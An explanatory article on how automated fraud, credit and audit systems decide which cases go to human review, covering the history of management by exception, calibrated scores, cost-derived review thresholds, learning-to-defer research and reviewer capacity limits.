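# Management by exception in automated decision systems: how cases are chosen for human review and how the thresholds are set

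## What management by exception is and how a review band works

Under management by exception, managers deal only with departures from what they expect, and routine matters go ahead without them. Banks, insurers, shops and online platforms now apply this to decisions made by software. A program decides most cases itself, such as whether to approve a payment or leave a post up, and passes the rest to an employee. A large online shop takes far more orders than its staff can read, so someone has to decide in advance which ones a person will check.

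The idea got its name in factory management. In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials every sheet and believes that he is keeping in touch with the business. Under Taylor's remedy, the "exception principle", an assistant goes through condensed reports on every part of the works, compares the figures with past averages or set standards, and marks "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager reads the marked items in a few minutes and has time left for policy and for judging the people under him. This method requires a standard to compare the figures with, and Taylor spends many pages on how to set one.

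By 1961 a computer could do the assistant's job. Owen Smith, an executive at a Chicago data-processing firm, warned a meeting of cost accountants that the new machines would soon overwhelm managers with paper; one sales manager's daily report stood four feet high. In the talk, printed in Computers and Automation (1961), he proposed Taylor's principle as the solution. At the Cummins Engine Company in Indiana, an IBM 650 compared the estimated monthly demand for each part with an upper and a lower control limit once a week. The production-control group got a notice only when demand went outside the limits, and then reviewed the part and acted. Smith stressed that management must set such limits, because a computer "can only decide on the basis of decision rules established by management".

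In the late 1980s, American Express's computer handled most card charges alone and sent the exceptions to a human authorizer while the customer waited at the till, according to Kingston's *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (1989). It typically referred a charge if the cardholder had not paid earlier charges, or if the size or frequency of the spending looked like fraud. To advise the authorizers, the company built the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system (a program that encodes the know-how of experienced staff). In validation tests it handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, compared with an average of 85% for the human authorizers, but it could not take into account a cardholder's explanation that his wife had just had a premature baby.

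A few years later, the program had moved to an earlier stage of the process. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes how the main authorization system passed doubtful charges to the Authorizer's Assistant, which settled those it could and sent the rest to a person with a recommendation. Handling the main system's exceptions had become the Assistant's routine work, and "referral reduction" was by then a stated goal.

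Modern scoring systems also reverse the older arrangement. At Cummins, the middle of the range was routine and people reviewed the two extremes. In a typical fraud system, the software handles the clearly safe and clearly bad cases, and people review those in the middle, where the score is too uncertain to decide the case. "Exception" has come to mean doubtful more than unusual, so a very strange case with a confident score does not count as one.

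### One payment, from score to decision

Suppose a shopper orders a $240 camera lens from an online shop, using an account opened that morning. *Fraud scores explained*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, describes what fraud software does in the next few milliseconds. The software gathers signals such as the amount, the country of the card, the device and the age of the account. It compares them with patterns from past payments, gives more weight to the more informative ones, and produces a score, which is ideally the probability of the outcome being predicted, in this case fraud.

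The shop has fixed two thresholds beforehand, a lower one *L* and an upper one *U*. Writing *p* for the score:

- if *p* is below *L*, the software approves the payment;
- if *p* is at least *L* but below *U*, the payment goes to a person;
- if *p* is at or above *U*, the software refuses it.

The review band is the range of scores between *L* and *U*. With *L* at 0.10 and *U* at 0.60, a lens order that scores 0.27 falls in the band and is held for an employee, who might compare the billing and delivery addresses or call the customer before deciding. Some shops first ask the shopper for extra proof of identity, which is cheaper than having an employee review the order.

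A false approval lets through a fraudulent payment, and a false refusal turns away an honest customer. According to *An Optimization Framework for Improving Authorization Decisions on Credit Card Transactions* (2021), wrong approvals increase a card lender's bad balances and wrong refusals damage the customer's experience. Employees make both errors too, so human review does not guarantee a correct decision. The right values for *L* and *U* depend on what each error and each review costs.

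Suppose 10,000 orders arrive in a month, of which 9,300 score below 0.10, 500 fall in the band and 200 score 0.60 or more. The review rate, the share of all cases that a person examines before the decision takes effect, is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The automation rate, the share decided without a person examining them, is 95%. This includes the 200 refusals, so the automation rate is a flawed measure of convenience. The width of the band is a poor guide to either rate. This band covers half of the scale but contains only 5% of orders, because most payments score close to zero.

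All of this depends on the score being calibrated, which means that about 20% of cases scored at 0.2 turn out positive (in this example, fraudulent). With a calibrated score, the shop can estimate the software's errors before any outcome is known. The expected number of false approvals is the sum of the scores, *p*, over the approved orders, and the expected number of false refusals is the sum of 1 − *p* over the refused orders. If the 9,300 approved orders average 0.01, about 93 of them will be fraudulent. If the 200 refused orders average 0.80, about 40 came from honest customers.

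A score can rank payments in the right order and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.2 to payments of which only 5% are fraudulent. The shop believes that one in five of the payments its staff review at that score is fraudulent, when the true rate is one in twenty, so it may well have put *L* in the wrong place.

Stripe's Radar product uses this design to screen payments. It scores each payment from 0 to 99 and, by default, treats 65 or above as elevated risk and blocks payments at 75 or above as high risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. If the merchant's plan includes a review queue, staff can review payments that score from 65 to 74. Otherwise, Radar allows those payments by default.

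In Stripe's sample record for a payment that scored 68, the card network has already approved the charge while the payment is in manual review. The reviewer is therefore presumably deciding whether to ship the goods or refund the money. This counts as review "before the decision takes effect" if the decision is whether to ship or refund, but not if it is whether to approve the charge.

Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* defines the classic risk score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning, which is a notice that a payment may have been fraudulent. The score probably ranks payments rather than giving a literal percentage, because otherwise the default would let through payments with a 64% chance of one of these outcomes, which few merchants would knowingly accept. A merchant who wants a probability has to calculate it from the outcomes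 of past payments at each score. Scores from different vendors are not comparable either, and Stripe's guide warns that a "high" score in one system may mean moderate risk in another.

False approvals are easier to measure than false refusals. In the survey behind the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants reported that on average 3.5% of accepted orders turned out to be fraudulent, up from 3.0% a year earlier, and that they refused 5.2% of orders on suspicion of fraud. The first figure measures false approvals by software and staff together, but the second includes correct refusals as well as false ones, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. A refused order can't lead to a cardholder's dispute, so the absence of a dispute doesn't show that the customer was honest. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which earlier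 decisions determine which cases' true outcomes can occur or be observed.

### Four arrangements that people call human review

A referral sends a case to a person before the decision takes effect. Fraud teams call it an alert and insurance claims departments call it a pend. The trigger can be a score in the review band or a plain rule. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the example of a merchant who reviews every payment above $1,000 made with a prepaid card, whatever its score.

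In a random audit, a person checks randomly chosen cases that the software has already decided, in order to find out how often it is wrong. The individual decision usually stands. An appeal starts when the person affected asks for somebody to look again. Appeals give a skewed picture of the errors because they can reveal honest orders that the shop refused but not fraudulent orders that it accepted, since a thief won't complain.

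Under case-by-case approval, the software only makes recommendations, and an employee must approve each decision before it takes effect. The nominal review rate is 100%, but how useful the reviews are depends on whether the employee has the time and information to disagree with the software.

The same 95% automation rate can describe different arrangements for human review. In the shop with 10,000 orders, the 500 reviewed orders are referrals. If an employee also checks a random 200 of the other 9,500 orders for mistakes, the automation rate is still 95%, because the check comes after the decision. The rate also stays the same if 30 customers write in about automatic refusals and an employee reconsiders each one. The shop might instead abolish the band, use a single cutoff for most goods, and require an employee to approve every order in one risky product line. If that line brings in 500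 orders a month, the shop's overall automation rate is still 95%, although no order in that line is approved automatically.

If an employee had to approve all 10,000 orders, the automation rate would be zero. A company could mistakenly report 95% by counting an order as automated whenever the employee accepted the system's recommendation. The 95% would be the share of recommendations that staff accepted, with the other 5% being overrides, in which staff decided differently from the system. Comparing published automation rates therefore requires knowing which of these two quantities each company counted.

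The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed this confusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a digest by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists as myths the beliefs that human supervision means decisions are not automated and that systems reliably hand over to people in unusual situations. According to the digest, most systems cannot judge their own limits accurately enough to do this.

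The main weakness of a review band is that it sends only cases with middling scores to review, so it misses those where the model is confidently wrong. If thieves find a method that looks just like ordinary shopping, their orders may score 0.02 and go through without review. The thieves will not appeal, so the shop learns of the loss when the real cardholders dispute the charges, or earlier if a random audit picks up one of the orders and the auditor spots the fraud.

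### Who draws the line

In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) wrote that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design, and that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight than low-risk processing. To apply this distinction, someone still has to define "high-risk" with a number or a rule.

For Smith in 1961, setting the line was management's job. At American Express thirty years later, managers could change it from day to day. The Credit Assistant, a companion program for reviewing risky accounts, had a control panel that let a manager give the program more authority to resolve certain cases alone when volumes were unexpectedly high. Dzierzanowski and colleagues count this among the system's strengths. The adjustment was a response to the staff's workload rather than to any drop in the accounts' risk.

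A merchant who follows Stripe's current recommendation picks one of three settings, which favour protection, revenue or a balance of the two, and Stripe's models set the blocking thresholds to match. Another control can tighten these thresholds automatically during an attack and relax them afterwards. Merchants can still enter their own threshold for fraudulent disputes and test it against past payments before it goes live, but Stripe is phasing out the older blocking rule based on the classic risk score.

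Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform, including how often they flag honest customers. Merchants choosing a setting see only a projection, based on the last four months of payments, of how much fraud it would block and how many payments it would accept. The threshold between automatic and human decisions can move because somebody measured the errors, because the review queue grew too long, or because a vendor changed a default.

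## Deriving the thresholds from the costs of error and review

The shop in the camera-lens example used thresholds of 0.10 and 0.60, which were given without a derivation. It could have calculated them from the costs of approving a fraud, refusing an honest customer and reviewing a case. The arithmetic is easy, but the resulting thresholds change a great deal if reviewers make mistakes or the scores are not true probabilities.

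### Chow's rule

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. Poor print and noise in the equipment left some characters ambiguous, and a machine could reject those instead of guessing. Chow, who worked at the computer maker Burroughs, looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost, or with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957).

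Under Chow's rule, a system rejects a case whenever the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose a wrong guess at a character costs 1 and a rejection costs *t*. If the most likely reading has a probability of 0.85, guessing has an expected cost of 0.15, so the machine should reject the character if *t* is below 0.15. Chow returned to the subject in 1970 and worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

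A payment is either fraudulent or honest, and with two outcomes the rule sends a payment to review when its estimated probability of fraud is between *t* and 1 − *t*. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, this review band runs from 0.10 to 0.90. The midpoint is always 0.5 because the rule assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is true for few shops.

### Unequal costs

Let *p* be the probability that an order is fraudulent, *L* the shop's loss from approving a fraud, *G* the cost of refusing a good customer and *c* the cost of a review. *L* no longer stands for the lower threshold, as it did in the lens example. Each amount is the extra cost compared with the right decision on the same order. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that it is easy to measure entries in the same cost table from different baselines, and gives an example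 from a published set of German loan data.

The shop has three options for each order, with these expected costs:

- approving it costs *pL*;
- refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*G*;
- sending it to a reviewer who is always right costs *c*.

Review is the cheapest option when *c* is less than both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*, which means when

*c*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*G*.

With *L* = $200, *G* = $40 and *c* = $4, the lower threshold is 4/200 = 0.02 and the upper one is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. The lens order scored 0.27. Approving it would cost the shop $54 on average and refusing it $29.20, so the $4 review is the least expensive option.

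A shop with no reviewers needs only one cutoff, at the score where approving and refusing cost the same. That score is *G*/(*L* + *G*), or 40/240 = 0.167. Elkan points out that refusing a payment that is probably legitimate can be rational. The lens order is 73% likely to be legitimate, but the shop should still refuse it if nobody can check it. This calculation is now routine enough that scikit-learn, an open-source machine learning library, includes a tool that tunes a cutoff from a table of costs.

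Review saves the most at this same score of 0.167, where either automatic decision costs $33.33. If a review also cost $33.33, the two thresholds would meet, and if it cost more, the shop should review nothing. Doctors face the same limit with diagnostic tests, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study set in rural Burkina Faso, calls it the "maximal test cost".

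The costs also differ from order to order. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a $20 benefit because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment therefore leaves the bank $30 worse off than refusing it if the payment is $10, and $1,020 worse off if it is $1,000. If a perfect review costs $4, the lower threshold is 0.13 for the small payment and 0.004 for the large one. A merchant who reviews all large payments of a certain kind, whatever their score, approximates a threshold that falls as the amount rises.

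### Reviewers who make mistakes

The problem of fallible reviewers also arises in medicine, where a doctor can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated or order a test that is sometimes wrong. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer derived the two probabilities of disease between which the test is worth ordering. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) restates Pauker and Kassirer's formulas and finds part of the idea in Peirce's 1884 calculation of the profit from imperfect tornado forecasts.

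A human reviewer can take the place of the test. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of frauds and refuse 5% of good customers. The expected cost of a review, in dollars, is then

4 + 0.20 × 200*p* + 0.05 × 40(1 − *p*) = 6 + 38*p*.

Approval costs 200*p*, so review becomes cheaper than approval at *p* = 6/162 = 0.037. Refusal costs 40(1 − *p*) and becomes cheaper than review at *p* = 34/78 = 0.436. If *m* is the share of frauds that reviewers miss and *f* the share of good customers they refuse, the general formulas are:

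- lower threshold = (*c* + *fG*) / ((1 − *m*)*L* + *fG*);
- upper threshold = ((1 − *f*)*G* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*G* + *mL*).

The band has shrunk from 0.02–0.90 to 0.037–0.436, mostly at the top, where refusing an order outright costs less than reviewing it. For example, refusing an order that scores 0.60 costs $16 on average, because 40% of such orders are honest. Reviewing it costs $28.80 on average, mainly because the reviewer lets through one fraud in five, and each of those costs $200.

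*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a test is useful only if its result can change the decision. If a reviewer clears the order that scored 0.60, the probability of fraud falls to 0.24, which is still above the single cutoff of 0.167. The shop should refuse the order even if the reviewer approves it, so it should skip the $4 review.

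Böttcher and Felder show that the gain from an imperfect test also peaks at the single cutoff. Here that cutoff is 0.167, where a review saves $21. A review at 0.50, where the model is least certain, loses $5. Managers who send staff the orders nearest 0.50 are following Chow's symmetric rule even though the two kinds of error have unequal costs.

The table shows how the thresholds change when one factor is varied at a time. A "fallible reviewer" misses 20% of frauds and refuses 5% of good customers.

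| Situation | Single cutoff without review | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 0.167 | 0.020 | 0.900 |
| Fallible reviewer | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.436 |
| Fallible reviewer, review costs $8 | 0.167 | 0.062 | 0.385 |
| Fallible reviewer, approved fraud costs $400 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.288 |
| Fallible reviewer, refused good customer costs $80 | 0.286 | 0.049 | 0.621 |
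| Reviewer misses 10% of frauds, refuses 5% of good customers | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.586 |

When fraud becomes more expensive, the whole band moves down. The shop then reviews some orders it used to approve and refuses some it used to review.

*G* is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it includes whatever the insulted customer would have bought later. A manager may prefer to pick a threshold by feel, but research on tuberculosis suggests that this can give a very different answer from the formula. In a 2014 study by Sreeramareddy, reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh typically put the threshold for starting treatment at a 25% chance of disease, but their own judgments of the harms, costs and regret involved implied 2%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about harm from an unnecessary treatment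 than about harm from a missed disease. The formula may therefore omit something that matters to them, and the lower figure is not necessarily right. Working backwards from a threshold to the costs it implies is still a useful check. For example, a shop with *L* = $200 and a single cutoff of 0.50 is behaving as if refusing one good customer costs it $200.

### Fewer cases in the same band

None of the formulas includes the model's accuracy. If the shop buys a better model and nothing else changes, its thresholds stay at 0.037 and 0.436, but fewer orders fall between them.

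Suppose 300 of 10,000 orders are fraudulent. The old model gives 9,000 orders a score of 0.01, 900 a score of 0.15 and 100 a score of 0.75. The new model separates the orders more sharply, giving 9,400 a score of 0.01, 400 a score of 0.15 and 200 a score of 0.73. Both models are calibrated, and each model's scores add up to 300, the number of fraudulent orders. With the same thresholds, the new model reduces the review rate from 9% to 4% and the expected total cost from $29,530 to $25,640.

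A change in *c*, *L*, *G* or the reviewers' accuracy moves the thresholds, which can also lower the review rate. If reviews become more expensive or reviewers become less accurate, the band narrows and employees see fewer cases, even though the software is no better. A falling review rate is therefore weak evidence that the software has improved unless the organisation also publishes its thresholds.

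In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated how much a wider band improves decisions. They drew scores for 10,000 cases at a time from a distribution with one hump near 0 and another near 1. The humps were equal in one version, most cases scored high in another, and most scored low in the third. They tried 900 pairs of thresholds, with the lower between 0.01 and 0.50 and the upper between 0.50 and 0.99, and ran each pair 100 times.

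Their main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of positive decisions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the system finds). With equal humps, the best pair of thresholds that sent no more than 20% of cases to a person reached an F1 of about 0.93. With no review and a single cutoff of 0.50, the same scores would give about 0.88. In all three versions, further review kept helping, but by less and less. Precision rose steeply with a little review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

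The version with mostly low scores needed more review to reach a given F1. The likely cause is F1 itself, which doesn't count correctly dismissed negatives, so errors lower it more when positives are rare, as they are in fraud. Muric and Minton attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but the two humps in their score distributions are mirror images, so all three versions have the same share of uncertain scores.

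Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right, so in their model extra review can be wasteful but never harmful. With the fallible reviewer in the table, every extra order the shop reviews above 0.436 loses money. The simulations could not have found the shop's best setting anyway, because they included no upper threshold below 0.50.

They also applied the method to a working system that matches records referring to the same thing, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to a person. They had no true answers for these pairs, so they calculated the expected errors from the system's own scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. If the system was overconfident, the estimated F1 is too high.

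### When the scores are not probabilities

Miscalibrated scores can lead the shop to decide orders automatically when review would cost less. Suppose 10% of the orders that score 0.02 are fraudulent. The shop approves them at an average cost of $20 each, when sending them to the fallible reviewer would cost $9.80. If 30% of the orders that score 0.50 are fraudulent, the shop refuses them at an average cost of $28 each, when review would cost $17.40.

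Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every signal as independent evidence. A new account, a new device and a new delivery address often occur together, but such a model would count each one separately. Its scores therefore tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases correctly. This overconfidence leaves fewer cases in the review band, as a better model would. Telling the two apart requires the true outcomes of the automatically decided cases, not just the review rate.

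A good model can also become miscalibrated when conditions change. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores when the share of fraudulent orders changes but fraudulent and honest orders each look the same as before. If fraud rises from 1% to 3% of orders, the odds of fraud on every order roughly triple. An order with a score of 0.015 now has a fraud probability of about 0.045, so it belongs in the band, but the software will keep approving it until somebody corrects the scores. If thieves change their methods, the formula's assumption no longer holds and the shop needs new data.

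The usual remedy is to find the best threshold by trial instead of using the theoretical one. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, recommend measuring the actual costs at many cutoffs on data that the model was not trained on, and choosing the cutoff with the lowest cost. On the German loan data, the best cutoff for one popular type of model was far from the theoretical value of 0.75. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class does better. The paper illustrates this with a test on satellite-type sensor images. Both methods need true outcomes for cases on both sides of the threshold, so both are subject to the problem of selective labels.

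### Learning to defer

Even with calibrated scores, the derivation has a gap because it assumes that reviewers have the same error rates on every order. Suppose two orders both score 0.27. For the first, a phone call to the customer usually settles whether the order is fraudulent, and reviewers miss only 5% of such frauds. If the second is fraudulent, a thief has taken over an old account and every detail matches, so reviewers miss 70% of such frauds. With the other costs unchanged, reviewing the first order costs $8.16 and reviewing the second costs $43.26, while refusing either costs $29.20. The shop should review the first and refuse the second, but no pair of thresholds on the score can do both because the two scores are equal.

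In a medical example from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), a model has low confidence on melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary reject rule would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide instead. Madras and colleagues propose "learning to defer", in which developers train the model on the errors of the whole system. The training loss counts the model's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases it passes on, plus an optional penalty for each referral. They prove that the ordinary reject rule is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

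Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second program to simulate the human because real decisions were hard to obtain. In one experiment they gave the simulated person extra information but flipped 30% of its answers for one group, such as younger defendants. The trained system sent the simulated person fewer cases from that group and more from the other. The best versions were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone. The experiment left out their simpler version, which sets two thresholds on a score, because it can't take account of who the case concerns.

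Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Their method adds "defer" to the answers the model can give, and training rewards that answer on cases where the expert was right.

This requires knowing what the expert decided on each training case. Mozannar and Sontag recognise that such data can be prohibitively expensive, and tested a workaround on photographs in ten categories. They had human labels for about 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000, so they trained a second model to predict which of the unlabelled photographs a person would get wrong. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for a simpler method that compares the confidence of separate models of the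 classifier and the expert. It also passed 48% of the photographs to the person, compared with 21% for the simpler method. Referrals were free in this experiment, but if each cost $4, a business might well prefer the less accurate system because it refers fewer cases.

Fraud teams have a harder version of the data problem. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that analysts may see only about 5% of purchases, the ones that were difficult for the model. A model of the analysts built from those cases may be badly wrong about the rest, so the method for filling gaps in the photograph data fails here. They add that a model trained to leave certain cases to people becomes useless on those cases, so it can't give analysts a helpful score or take over when they are away. The training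 method also doesn't account for how many cases a team can handle.

Madras and colleagues suggested collecting decisions from many people, perhaps through crowdsourcing, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. This is more plausible for photographs than for payment fraud, where the reviewer needs training and access to customer records. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) still describes learning to defer as a method that starts from a data set of cases, true answers and expert predictions. Researchers are trying to relax this requirement. For example, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses fewer examples from each expert, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the set of experts to change.

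A fraud team can get part of the benefit without any of these methods by measuring its reviewers' error rates and calculating thresholds separately for each type of order. To measure error rates on orders the reviewers don't normally see, the team has to send them a random sample of those orders and pay for the reviews.

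## Reviewer capacity in fraud and money-laundering queues

Most fraud teams have a fixed number of analysts, and each analyst can review only so many orders in a day. The cost formulas leave out this limit, because they assume that a shop can buy as many reviews as it likes at $4 each. Until the manager hires more analysts, the thresholds can't send the team more orders than it can review.

### Filling the day

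The shop whose reviewers miss 20% of frauds and refuse 5% of good customers might employ five analysts who can each review 50 orders a day. Their wages would be the same whether they reviewed 200 orders or 250, so the shop can ignore the $4 cost of a review when deciding which orders to review that day. The gain from a review is then the cost of the cheaper automatic decision minus the cost of the reviewers' mistakes. For an order that scores 0.10, the cheaper automatic decision is approval, which costs $20 on average. The reviewers' mistakes cost $5.80 on average, so a review gains $14.20.

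On a normal day, 10,000 orders arrive, and reviewing 500 of them would bring some gain. The table ranks those 500 by the size of that gain. The other 9,500 score so low or so high that a review would do more harm than good.

| Score | Orders on a normal day | Gain per review | Running total, normal day | Running total, orders doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | $22.40 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.15 | 60 | $22.30 | 100 | 200 |
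| 0.30 | 30 | $14.60 | 130 | 260 |
| 0.10 | 70 | $14.20 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.06 | 100 | $7.72 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.40 | 20 | $6.80 | 320 | 640 |
| 0.04 | 180 | $4.48 | 500 | 1,000 |

The team works down the list and reaches its limit of 250 reviews halfway through the orders that score 0.06. The last review gains $7.72 and one more would gain the same, so an extra review is worth $7.72, which economists call a shadow price. Replacing the $4 in the earlier formulas with $7.72 gives the day's thresholds, 0.060 and 0.388.

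The manager can also use the shadow price to decide whether to hire. A sixth analyst would add $386 a day in value and cost $200. A tenth would add $224, still slightly more than the cost, but an eleventh would have no cases worth reviewing.

Many teams start with the highest score below the refusal threshold and work down. In this example that costs only $18 on a normal day, because the analysts read nearly the same orders either way. It costs more on a busy day, when they spend their time on orders scoring 0.40 and never reach many of those at 0.15.

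### When orders double

Suppose a holiday sale doubles the number of orders without changing the mix of scores. The five analysts now reach their limit among the orders that score 0.30, and the value of an extra review rises to $14.60. The review band shrinks from both ends, to 0.102–0.300. The software approves every order that scores 0.06 or 0.10, and the review rate falls from 2.5% to 1.25%, although the model is as good as it was the day before. The shop loses $2,906 more that day than it would with a team twice the size, and the extra 250 reviews would have cost $1,000. If the analysts worked strictly by score, the shop would lose about another $700.

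The manager could leave the thresholds alone and let the queue grow. The software then refers 500 orders a day, the analysts clear 250, and after three days of the sale 750 orders are waiting. When trade returns to normal, referrals fall to 250 a day, which only matches what the team clears, so the backlog stays. If the analysts review the oldest orders first, every customer in the band waits three days, and this continues until somebody works overtime or temporarily narrows the band.

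Waiting costs money too. Suppose another 5% of honest customers cancel each day their orders are in the queue, and each cancellation costs the shop $40. Delaying an order that scores 0.06 then costs about $1.90 a day on average. Reviewing it is worth $7.72, so after just over four days the shop would have done better to approve it without review. Doing the most valuable reviews first shortens the wait for those orders, but the ones at the bottom of the queue may never be reviewed, so the shop needs a time limit after which the software decides.

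### Matching cases to analysts

The ranking ignores differences between analysts. Researchers at Feedzai have tested whether it helps to match cases to particular analysts. Public records of real analysts' decisions were too scarce for this, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates a team of 50. It uses a public dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, and a formula for each analyst's chance of making a mistake on each application. Some of the analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some look at only a few details, and some are especially likely to reject honest older applicants. Each has a quota for every batch of 250 or 5,000 applications, and in some tests half the team is absent.

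The simplest policy ranks a batch by score, refuses the top 5%, hands the next applications to analysts at random until their quotas are full, and accepts the rest. Two more complex policies first predict how likely each analyst is to get each application wrong. One then gives each application in turn to the best analyst whose quota isn't full, while the other looks for the best assignment of the whole batch.

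Alves and colleagues counted each accepted fraud as a loss of 1 and each wrongly refused applicant as a loss of about 1/19. The total loss was 918 with the model alone. With a mixed team, it was between 746 and 768 under the simplest policy and between 765 and 790 under the elaborate ones. The elaborate policies probably did no better because the training records contained too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. Whole-batch assignment did have the lowest loss when all the analysts relied on the score, all used few details, or all were biased against older applicants, probably because such analysts are easier to predict.

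In the same results, extra review capacity soon did little to reduce losses. With a mixed team and no absences, the simplest policy lost about 753 on average when the analysts could review 20% of applications, and about 751 when they could review 50%. The additional reviews went to low-scoring applications, where the analysts seem to have caused about as much loss as they prevented.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) develops the whole-batch idea into a system called DeCCaF and tests it on teams of nine synthetic analysts. One model raises the alerts, with its threshold set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. It can learn this from ordinary work records, in which only one analyst has decided each case, whereas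 most learning-to-defer methods need data that is expensive to collect. A solver then searches for the assignment with the best expected result within everyone's quota. Software decides about a tenth of the alerts.

The tests combined the two alert levels with three ratios of error costs. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 1% to 19%, and by 8.4% on average, compared with assigning the same alerts at random. In the weakest case, with few alerts and a very low cost assigned to false refusals, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, and the second model ranked the analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would.

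DeCCaF was never tested against the simple score-ranked policy that had performed best with FiFAR's mixed team, and neither study used real analysts. A team with patchy records therefore has little reason to start with anything more elaborate than a ranked list. If matching gives the best analyst all the hardest cases, her error rate will also rise and she'll look worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases as well, which would allow a fair comparison and supply fresh training data.

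### Exceptions in auditing

A ranked list requires scores, but many systems flag cases by fixed rules instead. Internal auditors have struggled with this for decades. In "continuous auditing", software checks every transaction in an organisation's books and lists exceptions for an auditor to investigate. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* that such systems are little used because they produce more exceptions than anyone can follow up. If a rule flags purchases above $50,000 and yields 10,000 exceptions, the auditors can raise the limit to $75,000, but they won't know how many exceptions remain until they run the system again. When several rules overlap, the effect of changing one is even harder to predict.

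Their alternative is a model that gives every record a probability of being wrong, with a threshold that the auditors can raise or lower. They developed it at SPV, the Swedish agency that administers government pensions for 1.1 million people, where about 5% of the entries in the data were wrong. They call using the usual cutoff of 0.5 a critical mistake because errors are so much rarer than correct entries.

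Svanberg and colleagues write that the auditors would ideally stop when following up one more exception costs as much as finding it is worth. They had no precise figure for either amount, so at SPV they could use the threshold to control the workload but not to judge whether it was the right size. They estimate that the method also needs at least 1,000 known errors to learn from and an error rate above 1%. That rules out most accounting fraud, which they put at under 0.01% of records.

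They may judge rules too harshly. They cite a 2020 study by Rozario and Issa of duplicate payments in a US county, in which experts gave weights to warning signs and software ranked the exceptions by total weight. Auditors who followed up only the top 15% found between four-sevenths and three-quarters of the errors. Any ranking lets a team start with the highest-ranked cases and stop when it runs out of time. A calibrated probability also lets the team estimate how likely the next review is to find a problem.

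### Testing around the line in money-laundering monitoring

Banks have to watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious customers to the authorities. Their software often raises alerts by rule, usually after the payment has gone through, and an analyst decides whether to file a report. Laundering that a bank misses doesn't show up as a loss, so the bank can't calculate a threshold from its losses as a shop can with fraud. Instead, banks set the threshold by sampling cases on both sides of it.

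Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $20,000 in cash in a month. For the above-the-line test, analysts look at 100 recent alerts between $20,000 and $25,000 and count how many were productive, meaning they led to a report. For the below-the-line test, they investigate 100 customers who deposited between $15,000 and $20,000 and so raised no alert. Ideally the analysts do not know which group a customer comes from. If they find one suspicious case above the limit and none below it, the bank has grounds for raising the limit. If they find eight above and six below, suspicious activity is almost as common just below the limit as just above it, and the bank should lower the limit.

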